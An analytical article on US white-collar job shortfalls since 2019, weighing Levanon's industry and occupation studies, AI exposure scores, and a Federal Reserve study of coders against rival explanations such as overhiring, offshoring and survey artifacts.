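Another test is whether other industries are also below trend. Employment outside the core grew 1.3 percent between January 2019 and January 2020. By October 2026 it was 3.5 percent below where that growth rate would have put it. The same calculation for the core, using its own growth over that year, gives a shortfall of 7.8 percent. The core fell much further below its trend than the rest of the economy did, but if the factors that slowed hiring elsewhere slowed it equally in the core, they account for nearly half of the core's shortfall.

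One such cause is the supply of workers. The US labor force was about 170.7 million in both January 2025 and October 2026, although annual updates to BLS's population estimates make the comparison inexact. With unemployment at 4.1 percent in October, employers could hardly have filled 3 million more white-collar jobs without drawing many workers from other industries. The gap therefore doesn't measure how many people AI has put out of work. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes AI's effect on overall employment as small so far. A small overall effect is compatible with a large shift away from office work.

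Timing also limits how much of the gap AI can explain. About two-thirds of the February 2026 gap already existed in January 2025. Axios' February report suggests that companies corrected overhiring in 2023, streamlined work in 2023 and 2024, and only in 2025 and 2026 began to cut further because of AI, or because they expected it to improve soon. If that is right, AI accounts mainly for the more recent part of the gap.

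Even a permanent gap could have causes other than AI. Manufacturing employment plunged in the 2001 recession and was still 18 percent below its 2000 level in 2006, long after the wider job market had recovered, according to Axios' June report. Offshoring and competition from China were major reasons. Information employment began falling about a year after the dot-com crash of 2000 and kept falling for about a decade, according to Wolf Street. Both declines began with a downturn and continued after it ended, and generative AI played no part in either. Levanon's method can show that a change is structural, but it can't show whether the cause is AI, offshoring or some other way of reorganizing office work.

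### What to watch in payrolls and output

Levanon's first indicator is whether the gap narrows as conditions stabilize, as it should if the cause isn't structural. By one measure, conditions have improved. Unemployment fell to 4 percent in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), from 4.5 percent a year earlier. But the gap grew to about 3.4 million.

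But this indicator is biased toward a structural explanation. The benchmark now rises by about 59,000 jobs a month, so the gap widens whenever the core adds fewer than that, even if the core is growing. A shock that eliminated jobs once and then faded would leave a permanent gap unless the core later grew faster than it did before the pandemic. The core's growth rate is more informative than the gap, and so far it isn't returning to 1.9 percent. In the three months to November, the core added about 45,000 jobs in total, and over the year it lost about 15,000.

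The sectors have also begun to diverge. Over the year to November, professional and business services gained 197,000 jobs, about 0.9 percent, while information lost 109,000 and financial activities lost 103,000. None of the three is growing fast enough to close its gap, but the turnaround in professional and business services, the largest sector, is what one would expect if overhiring had held it back and the correction had ended.

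Revisions could change these gaps, especially the one for information. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) compares the payroll estimates for March 2026 with tax records. It finds 87,000 more jobs in information than the survey showed, 85,000 more in financial activities, and 76,000 fewer in professional and business services. These changes would reduce the overall gap by only about 96,000 jobs, but the change for information equals about a third of the shortfall Levanon reported in that sector. BLS will publish final figures in February 2027. Its previous annual revision lowered total employment for March 2025 by 898,000, according to BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026), so a gap calculated from one year's data is not directly comparable with one calculated from the next year's.

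The second indicator is whether output and hiring start to grow together again. Levanon's published comparison ends in the third quarter of 2025, and updating it requires the BEA's newer and revised industry figures. Payrolls in the core have been flat over the past year, so any growth in its output has come from higher output per employee. Hiring could catch up with output, as it did in past expansions, which would count against a structural break. But the gap between their growth rates could also close because output stalls, which would be a sign of weak demand.

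## Comparing occupations within the same industries

Industry payroll data can show that banks employ fewer people than expected, but not which occupations account for the shortfall. In August 2026 Levanon published a study of occupations based on OEWS, an employer survey that counts jobs by occupation and industry. He wanted to separate occupations that are shrinking within industries from those that are shrinking only because they are common in shrinking industries. He found that clerical employment had turned from growth to decline within industries, while employment growth in management, engineering and science had sped up.

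### How the comparison works

The procedure is short enough to repeat with the public files:

1. Take the number of jobs in each combination of detailed occupation and broad industry sector, such as bookkeepers in construction. Each combination is a cell. Drop cells with fewer than 50 employees.
2. Calculate the change in the logarithm of each cell's employment over the period. Cap the most extreme 1 percent of changes at either end.
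3. Run a regression that explains these changes by an effect for each industry and an effect for each occupation, giving more weight to cells that had more employees at the start.
4. Shift the occupation effects so that their employment-weighted average is zero, and convert them to annual rates.

The regression is

$$\Delta \ln E_{oi} = \alpha_i + \beta_o + \varepsilon_{oi}$$

*E* is employment of occupation *o* in industry *i*, α is the industry effect, β is the occupation effect, and ε is the remainder that neither effect explains. Levanon calls β industry-controlled growth.

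Suppose half of an occupation's jobs are in an industry shrinking by 2 percent a year and half are in one growing by 3 percent. If the occupation had kept pace with its industries, it would have grown 0.5 percent. If it actually shrank by 4 percent, its industry-controlled growth is about −4.5 percent. The regression estimates all the industry and occupation effects together, so an industry that employs many clerks isn't counted as declining just because clerks are declining everywhere.

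The within-industry comparison only works for occupations that several industries employ. Levanon measures an occupation's spread by its effective number of industries, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared industry shares, and requires a value of at least 2. An even split between two industries gives exactly 2 and passes, while a 60/40 split gives 1/(0.36 + 0.16), or 1.92, and fails. Any occupation with more than about 71 percent of its jobs in one industry also fails, which removes most of health care and education. The remaining occupations cover about 46 percent of employment. Levanon warns against assuming that the others are safe, because the comparison doesn't measure them.

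Levanon runs the comparison for 2015–19 and for 2023–25. The government revised its occupation codes in between, so he matches old codes to new ones with a conversion table called a crosswalk. The revision split computing jobs too finely to match, so he reports only the later period for those jobs.

### Which occupations shrank

| Occupation or group | 2015–19 (% a year) | 2023–25 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
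| Customer service representatives | +3.2 | −4.2 |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8 | −4.4 |
| Office supervisors | +1.2 | −2.4 |
| Secretaries | −2.5 | +0.9 |
| Art and design workers | +2.8 | −2.7 |
| Human resources specialists | +6.6 | +1.6 |
| Managers of functions such as finance | +4.7 | +5.5 |
| Engineers | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Life scientists | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| Lawyers | +1.8 | +2.5 |

Bookkeepers also went from growth to decline. Programmers, web developers and software testers declined in 2023–25, while software developers grew about 2 percent a year, information security analysts about 5 percent and data scientists about 17 percent.

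All these figures are relative to the average job. If employment as a whole is growing 1 percent a year, an occupation at −0.5 is still adding jobs. Some occupations must be negative even in a boom, because the average is set to zero. Levanon points out that most major occupation groups grew and concludes that there is no economy-wide employment problem. His figures can't show that, since they would be the same if every occupation had lost another 5 percent of its jobs.

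Employment of customer service representatives fell in absolute terms. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists 2.86 million jobs. The Daily Herald reported a loss of 130,180 jobs, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, which implies that about 2.58 million were left. Employment therefore fell by about 5 percent a year from May 2023 to May 2025, slightly faster than the industry-controlled rate.

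### Testing the exposure scores

Levanon then compared industry-controlled growth with the AI exposure scores of Felten and Eloundou across 29 white-collar occupation groups. The correlation was +0.28 for the Felten score and +0.05 for the Eloundou score; it would be clearly negative if exposure predicted job losses. The Felten score ranks managers, analysts and lawyers among the most exposed, and most of them were in groups that grew. The Eloundou score ranks some clerical work near the top, but also much of the growing professional work.

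He concludes that when a study compares employment with these scores and finds no effect, the result mostly reflects how the scores measure exposure. This could apply to EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025), which found that unemployment rose 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and 0.94 points among the least exposed. If the top fifth includes both shrinking clerical jobs and growing managerial ones, its average can hide the clerical losses.

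But 29 groups are too few to establish a reliable ranking. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.59 for the correlation of +0.28, and from −0.32 to +0.41 for the correlation of +0.05, so neither can be distinguished from zero. The test makes a strong negative relationship unlikely, but Levanon's description of the actual order as "close to inverted" overstates the result. All 29 groups are also white-collar, so they differ less in exposure than the whole workforce does, which tends to weaken any correlation.

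Neither score was meant to forecast job losses. Anthropic's newer score, which the New York Fed used in its postings study, comes closer because it accounts for which tasks people use AI to automate, but Levanon didn't test it. The choice of measure affects which jobs count as most exposed. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) found that the Eloundou score and an earlier Anthropic measure, based on use of its AI, Claude, differ about half the time on which jobs belong in the most exposed fifth.

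Other evidence suggests that exposure can help locate job losses. The November 2025 version of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers mainly in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it. Eighteen occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI lost 0.2 percent of their jobs in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew 0.8 percent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026).

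### Codifiability

Levanon thinks the key difference between occupations is codifiability, his term for how completely a job can be reduced to a process that someone can specify and check. AI's effect depends on how much of a job remains once AI has taken over the tasks it can do. A records clerk would have little left to do, while a manager would still have to make decisions, persuade people and answer for the results. The task lists behind exposure scores omit accountability because it belongs to the position and isn't a task.

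Levanon says this differs from the old distinction between routine and nonroutine work. Translators declined, even though translation takes skill and few would call it routine, but a customer can specify what is wanted and check the output. He also compares computer programmers, who declined, with software developers, who grew. In the official classification, programmers write code to someone else's specification, while developers design the software.

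Levanon fitted this explanation after seeing the results, which weakens it. He publishes no codifiability score, so nobody can check its correlation the way he did for exposure. Secretaries' work seems clearly codifiable, yet their growth figure rose from −2.5 to +0.9. Levanon suggests that earlier automation had already removed the routine part of their work, but concedes that this is an after-the-fact explanation. Secretaries may not remain an exception, because the Daily Herald reports that those outside medical, legal and executive offices lost 1.8 percent of their jobs in the year to May 2025. A fair test would have people who haven't seen the growth figures rate each occupation's codifiability, then compare the ratings with later data.

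It would also need to outperform older measures. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) used OEWS data for 2019–24 to check Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2017 forecast of which jobs computers could take over. Many of the steepest losses in the high-risk group were in clerical and sales jobs, including telemarketers (down 51 percent) and switchboard operators (down 47 percent). Employment in 38 occupations with the most scope for AI use, judged from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, grew 4 percent.

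This seems to support the older forecast only partly. Average employment fell 3 percent in high-risk occupations and 6 percent in moderate-risk ones. The high-risk average includes fashion and other models, whose numbers more than doubled, and without them the decline is also about 6 percent. So the forecast identified several clerical occupations that shrank but did not rank the risks correctly, and roughly the same is true of codifiability now.

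### What else could have caused the declines

The industry control removes anything that affects all jobs in an industry equally, but not offshoring, which affects only some of them. Levanon accepts this limit. He also accepts that the method can't establish that a change in trend began with the arrival of generative AI, because white-collar hiring slowed generally in the same years. He is therefore more confident that technology caused the declines than that AI specifically did.

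Levanon argues that there is no reason a general hiring slowdown would hit the more codifiable of two related jobs harder. Staff turnover could be a reason, because a firm that stops hiring shrinks fastest in the jobs people leave most often. BLS projects about 289,500 openings a year for customer service representatives, all to replace people who change occupation or stop working. Leaving 45 percent of that many openings unfilled would account for the occupation's entire job loss in the year to May 2025 without any layoffs. In an occupation that only 4 percent of people leave each year, leaving the same share unfilled would cut employment by less than 2 percent.

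Overhiring is another possible explanation. A reader commenting on Levanon's post argued that organizations added too much customer service and administrative capacity between 2020 and 2022 and were bound to cut it. Household-survey figures in FRED's *Employed full time* (2026) fit that argument fairly well. The number of full-time customer service representatives rose from 1.86 million in 2021 to 2.16 million in 2023, fell to 1.94 million in 2024, and barely changed in 2025, at 1.93 million. These figures are noisier than OEWS and leave out part-timers. But almost the entire fall came in a single year, and the 2025 level was still above that of 2021. One would not expect that pattern if the cause were a technology that kept improving.

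Relabeling affects the computing results most. Levanon acknowledges that employers have been renaming programmers as developers for years. Crane and Soto found that people classified as software developers often mentioned writing code when they described their work to the Census Bureau. If the two jobs are that similar, the contrast between them is weak evidence that codifiability matters.

### Problems with comparing OEWS over time

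BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions* discourages using OEWS to study changes over time, mainly because each edition combines three years of survey responses. Levanon's starting point, the May 2023 edition, includes responses from as far back as November 2020, even though he says he drops the pandemic years. That edition also shares two of its six survey rounds with the May 2025 edition.

Averaging survey rounds can make an earlier drop look like a recent decline. Suppose an occupation's share of jobs in every industry fell by 6 percent in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and then stayed the same. If the original share is set at 100 and each round counts equally, the May 2023 edition averages four rounds at 100 and two at 94, which gives 98. The May 2025 edition gives 94 because all its rounds came after the drop. The study would show a decline of about 2 percent a year in 2023–25, even though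 the share didn't change in that period.

Changes in the survey make the earlier period harder to compare with the later one:

- **Occupation codes.** Levanon describes 2015–19 as entirely on the old codes, but according to BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, the May 2019 edition used a hybrid of old and new.
- **Who classifies jobs.** Until 2017 many employers sorted their own staff into a printed list of occupations. From November 2017 they reported job titles and duties, and BLS staff did the sorting. Four of the six rounds in the May 2019 edition used the new approach, and none in the May 2015 edition did.
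- **Estimation.** BLS introduced a new estimation method in May 2021, between the two periods.

None of these three changes occurred between the May 2023 and May 2025 editions, so the recent decline in clerical work is better supported than the claim that it reversed earlier growth.

### Are the estimates a floor?

Levanon argues that his estimates are a lower bound because nearly every limitation makes them understate the effect of technology. Controlling for industry removes any effect that reduces employment evenly across a sector. The pooled data contain little from 2025 and nothing from 2026, when AI adoption sped up. The figures are also net, so jobs that technology creates offset some of those it eliminates. He names one exception, which is that workers who go freelance appear in OEWS as lost jobs.

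The argument about the industry control is sound, but the argument about pooling holds only if the decline was accelerating. If the decline had slowed or stopped, as the household survey suggests for customer service, pooled data would keep showing a decline after it ended, and the estimate would overstate the decline in recent years.

Treating the estimate as a minimum for technology's effect also requires assuming that technology caused the whole measured decline. Offshoring, relabeling, turnover during a hiring freeze and the correction of overhiring all inflate the estimate, and nobody has measured by how much. The claim is even weaker for AI alone, because Levanon thinks AI mostly sped up automation that was already under way.

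### The Federal Reserve's study of coders

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, also control for industry, but they use the monthly household survey, which lets them look at timing. They study "coders", a group of occupations in which programming is important and which makes up about 3.7 percent of US employment. Their counterfactual is what coder employment would have been if coders had kept pace with everyone else in their industries:

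$$z_t = \sum_i s_{i,t-1}\, g_{i,t}$$

Here *s* is the share of coders who worked in industry *i* in the previous month, *g* is the growth of that industry's other jobs, and *z* is the expected growth for coders. This is the same calculation as the half-and-half example above, repeated every month.

Coder employment grew about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and about 1 percent a year afterward. Growth slowed by about 3.2 percentage points relative to the counterfactual, so conditions in coders' industries explain only a small part of the slowdown. Crane and Soto calculate that about 500,000 more coder jobs would otherwise have existed. They don't conclude that AI put 500,000 people out of work, because many would-be coders have probably found other jobs.

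In their main estimates, the occupations least exposed to AI showed no similar break. But the result loses statistical significance in roughly half of the estimates when the group counted as coders is made about 25 percent larger or smaller. The timing is also ambiguous. The gap widened noticeably only in mid-2024, which is consistent with a gradual response to AI, but a formal search for break points found one in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A tax change that year made software development more expensive for firms, and controlling for industry wouldn't remove its effect if it fell mainly on coders.

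This study provides an earlier baseline for computing, which Levanon's lacks. He treats growth among software developers as a sign that work requiring judgment has been spared. But developers make up more than a third of Crane and Soto's coders, and employment of coders as a group used to grow nearly 5 percent a year, so an occupation can grow 2 percent faster than the average job and still have slowed a great deal.

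Crane and Soto also tried their method on data from 1980 to 2012. Bookkeeper employment fell far behind the growth of bookkeepers' industries, so a decline in clerical jobs relative to their industries is not by itself a sign of generative AI. Bank tellers fell behind too. Cash machines replaced much of their work, but banks opened more branches, so the number of tellers stayed roughly flat. Figures that control for industry growth can show technology displacing an occupation within an industry, but not whether the same technology helped the industry grow.

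### What to watch in occupations

Levanon has made predictions specific enough to check:

- Each new OEWS edition, starting in 2027, will show a deeper clerical decline, with weakness spreading to professional work that follows set procedures.
- Human resources specialists and insurance underwriters, whose growth has stalled, will start to decline. Paralegals and junior analysts will come under pressure.
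- Claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators, all still growing or roughly flat, will turn down within two to three years, which means by August 2029 at the latest.

Levanon doesn't say whether a downturn means fewer jobs or just negative growth after controlling for industry, so anyone checking should report both. Paralegals would be an informative case because Crane and Soto's historical data show employment of paralegals and other legal support staff growing much faster than employment in their industries since the 1980s, so a decline would be a reversal. But if more than about 71 percent of paralegals work in one sector, they fail Levanon's threshold and only the headcount will be available.

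Customer service offers a quicker test because the forecasts differ so much. BLS projects that employment in the occupation will fall 5 percent from 2025 to 2035, but it has recently been falling by about that much every year. At that pace, it would fall about 40 percent over the decade.

A further fall in clerical employment in the 2027 edition would not be enough to prove Levanon right, because that edition could show a decline even if clerical employment had been stable since 2024. It will drop the survey rounds from November 2022 and May 2023 and add those from November 2025 and May 2026. But it will also be the first edition to share no rounds with the May 2023 edition, so comparing 2023 with 2026 will be cleaner than the comparison he had. The household survey, though noisier, can help show whether any further losses are recent.
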